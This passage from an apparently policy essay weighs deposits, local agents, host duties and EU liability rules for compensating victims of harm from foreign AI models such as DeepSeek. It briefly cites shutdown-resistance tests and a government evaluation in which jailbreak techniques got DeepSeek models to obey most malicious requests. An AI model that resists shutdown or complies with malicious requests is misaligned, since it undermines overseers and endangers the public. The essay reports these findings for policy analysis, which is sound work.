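Officials who wanted to base a requirement on collectability could consult past Chinese decisions on foreign judgments and update their estimate of collectability each year. Two founders of China Justice Observer maintain a record of these decisions, described in the *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2026). The evidence would justify requiring more from a developer that keeps all its assets in China than from a French one, but not a number as precise as $15 billion.

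### A deposit, an agent or a subsidiary

A $5 billion deposit in an American trust would remove most of these obstacles. The victims would still need a final American judgment, but no Chinese court would have to recognise it, and the money could not leave in the meantime.

The weakness is that DeepSeek could refuse to make the deposit. If shareholders expect a return six percentage points higher than the deposit earns, the deposit costs $300 million a year. Brand and Lambert cite estimates that DeepSeek may earn a gross margin of up to 90% on its models. Even at that margin, it would need $333 million a year in American sales to cover that cost, before paying its researchers. A company known for low prices might well leave the American market instead, and its weights would still be available to Americans.

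Requiring a local agent costs far less and would solve several enforcement problems. As a condition of serving American users, DeepSeek could be required to appoint someone to accept legal papers and to agree in writing to the authority of American courts. That would settle jurisdiction for most claims and prevent disputes over whether the papers were properly served. Because the company had agreed to be sued in the United States, an English or Singaporean court could enforce an American judgment against any assets there. A Chinese court would also have fewer reasons to refuse enforcement. But the agent would have no duty to pay the judgment, and DeepSeek could still decline to register.

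A requirement to open an American subsidiary helps only if the subsidiary has money and is liable for the damages. If DeepSeek set one up to sell subscriptions and victims sued it, the subsidiary would reply that the Hangzhou company had trained and released the model. Congress could make the subsidiary liable for everything its parent releases, and could use the Federal Reserve's rules for foreign banks as a model for making it hold capital. DeepSeek would then have the same reason to leave the American market as it would if it had to post a deposit.

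### Hosts, resellers and deployers

The alternative is to regulate companies already within regulators' reach. Thomas proposes a self-regulatory body for the main American developers and treats foreign models separately. He rejects full membership for foreign firms because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological testing, and because Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules.

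For closed foreign models, Thomas's law would bar cloud hosts, resellers and deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) from providing access unless the body had certified the version offered in America. A developer that wanted American business customers would have to cooperate. The Apple and Google refusals in Berlin suggest that the duty on intermediaries must be binding. Thomas accepts that blocking would not stop a determined individual, but he expects the rule to reach most business use, which accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk.

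Open models need a different arrangement, because a developer that gives its weights away has no reason to apply for approval. Thomas would put the burden on the companies that deploy these models in the United States.

1. The government supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed.
2. Someone who wanted a failed model on the registry could propose a fix and pay for a new test.
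3. Companies could deploy only registered models.
4. Each deployer would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

None of this requires anyone to hold money, but registration could carry a financial condition. That condition should apply to each host instead of each model. If ten hosts sold the same DeepSeek model and only the first to register it had to post a $2 billion bond, the other nine could wait and rely on that bond for free. Requiring every host to have coverage in proportion to its sales would prevent this. Each host could treat the cost as part of the price of the model, and a small host could buy a small policy.

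Cover proportionate to sales would still match potential harm poorly, since a host with $1 million of sales could serve a customer who attacks the power grid. A high flat minimum would exclude small hosts, while uncapped liability would have little effect on a host with only $5 million of assets. Large cloud companies could pay, but might drop DeepSeek's models to avoid the risk. Officials could accept that result for the most dangerous models, provided they intended it.

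The DHS order against DeepSeek already imposes a duty of this kind on many federal contractors, who must make a "reasonable inquiry" into their own and their subcontractors' products, according to Legal 500. Agencies can request exemptions within 60 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Brand and Lambert point out that the boundary is hard to draw. Nvidia has relied heavily on DeepSeek models to train its own Nemotron models, and it is unclear from the order whether Nemotron is covered. An insurance duty that applied to every product using DeepSeek's technology would raise the same question about Nemotron, an American product from one of the world's richest companies.

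In the long run, Thomas prefers a proposal by Google in which each country would test its own developers' models and recognise other countries' approvals. This resembles an equivalence determination, and would spare developers from repeating tests in every market. It requires a home regulator that other countries trust, however, and DeepSeek's ethics committee is part of the company. China may be moving towards more control over exports. Its commerce ministry has proposed requiring government approval before developers share frontier models abroad, but open-source technology would be approved automatically (Brand and Lambert). Even if mutual testing worked perfectly, it would not change the blackout victims' claim against DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

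### Europe's search for someone to sue

European law more often requires a foreign company to have someone in the EU who answers for it, but that person's obligations vary greatly.

| Rule | Who is in the EU | Does that person pay for the foreign firm's harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy law | Representative | No |
| AI Act | Authorised representative | Not under the act itself |
| New Product Liability Directive | Importer, representative or, failing them, a logistics provider | Yes, for defective products |
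| Medical-device rules | Authorised representative | Yes, if the maker breaks its own duties |

Under privacy law, a foreign company's representative is a contact point. The ICO's *European representatives* explains that appointing one does not change the company's own responsibility. Prighter, which represents DeepSeek on privacy, therefore gives Italians an address for complaints but no extra source of compensation.

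The AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models. A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, who checks and keeps its technical documents and deals with regulators. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 and expects developers to have appointed a representative already. Mätzler founded Prighter, which also represents AI developers. The office sent its first formal questions in late August, including to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

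Developers of open models are exempt from appointing a representative if the weights are public and anyone may use, change and share the model. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. A capable model trained with less computation could keep the exemption unless the European Commission designated it as posing systemic risk, and there might then be no one in Europe to contact about it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, where the act applies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine goes to the authorities and raises much the same collection problem as a judgment.

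The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim without proving carelessness. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model or sells it under its own name counts as a manufacturer.

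As worded, the directive might therefore also make a representative under the AI Act liable for compensation. That would turn a cheap administrative service into a serious risk, and representatives would probably demand insurance or collateral from developers before signing, so regulators would not need to estimate the risk themselves. But the developers exempt from having a representative are those that make their weights freely available.

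The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It would probably cover DeepSeek's chatbot, since the company uses people's data to improve its models, but whether it covers the company's free weights is less clear. A French company that builds a product with those weights is liable. Only individuals can get compensation under the directive, for death, injury and damage to private property or data, so businesses that lost money in the blackout would get nothing. Where nobody liable can pay, governments may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

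### The medical-device precedent

The European rule closest to a financial responsibility requirement covers medical devices. A manufacturer must have "sufficient financial coverage" for its potential liability, in proportion to the type of device, its risk and the size of the company. If a manufacturer outside the EU fails in its duties, its European representative is also liable for defective devices, and a patient can collect the full amount from either.

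The rule followed a scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone and went bankrupt in 2010. Its insurance covered only harm in France. A German patient argued that this discriminated against her, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that EU law did not forbid the limit. An AI regulator should check where a policy applies as well as how much it pays, because a Chinese policy for DeepSeek that covered only harm in China would not cover harm in Ohio.

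The medical device rule sets no specific amount of cover, and a small manufacturer may need less than a large one that makes an equally dangerous device. A representative can also have too little money to pay a judgment. If DeepSeek's representative had €1 million of assets and shared liability for a $5 billion judgment, its liability would add only €1 million to what victims could collect. A rule for AI would need to set minimum financial resources for the representative too, much as the Coast Guard approves the guarantors of foreign tankers.

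The medical approach works best for copied weights when someone turns them into a regulated product. A German company that built a diagnostic tool on DeepSeek's model would be the manufacturer and would need cover wherever the weights came from, so nobody would have to find or persuade DeepSeek.

### Who pays for a copy

The same weights could cause the blackout in four ways, and the victims' prospects would depend on who was running them.

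| Who runs the model | Who could pay | What a rule could secure beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, on its own servers | DeepSeek | A deposit, if it stays in the market |
| An American cloud company | The host, if it is liable | The host's insurance or capital |
| A start-up selling a modified version | The start-up, up to its few assets | Insurance, if the start-up registers |
| The attackers, on their own computers | The attackers | Nothing from them |

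The last row matters most for a deliberate attack, because criminals will not register, attest or buy insurance. The only dependable source of money would be a pool that pays victims regardless of who ran the model. Thomas's levy on computing power could finance such a pool. It would also collect something from attackers who rented American machines, but not from those who owned theirs.

The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for the weights they release and for any model derived from them. The Future of Life Institute's draft would also void contracts that make other companies reimburse the developer. But the draft defines a frontier developer by a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 probably used less than a tenth of that. The act would not normally cover the start-up that removed the safeguards either, so victims would have to sue it for negligence.

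### Would a stricter rule push users towards copies?

A requirement that made DeepSeek close its American service would send some users to other companies and some to unregistered copies of the same model, which lack DeepSeek's filters. If risk per user rose in the same proportion as in Concordia's shutdown tests, from 12 to 40, and the users who switched to other companies posed no risk, the rule would increase total risk once more than 30% of users moved to copies. Resistance to shutdown is a poor proxy for misuse, and other companies' models are not harmless, so the real threshold could be quite different.

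Tests of misuse gave similar results. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines and used 17 known tricks to get round the safeguards. Christakis reports that the models obeyed 94% to 100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. The DeepSeek models tested are now old, and the center did not compare them with DeepSeek's own filtered service.

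There is less evidence on how many people would move to copies. DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% while regulators were acting against it, but its largest shares were in China and in countries such as Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where Western regulators have no power, so the increase is weak evidence that bans in Europe drove Europeans to copies. Most consumers would probably not run a model with 552 billion parameters at home, but a software company could easily rent machines for it or find a host abroad that ignored American rules.

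A requirement that applied to every host, whatever model it offered, would give companies less reason to hide where their weights came from. Companies would also still have substitutes for DeepSeek's models. Reflection, an American company, released Beam in October 2026, which Brand and Lambert call the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. Copies of Beam are as easy to misuse anonymously as copies of DeepSeek's models, but victims with a claim against Reflection could at least sue in an American court and try to collect in the United States.
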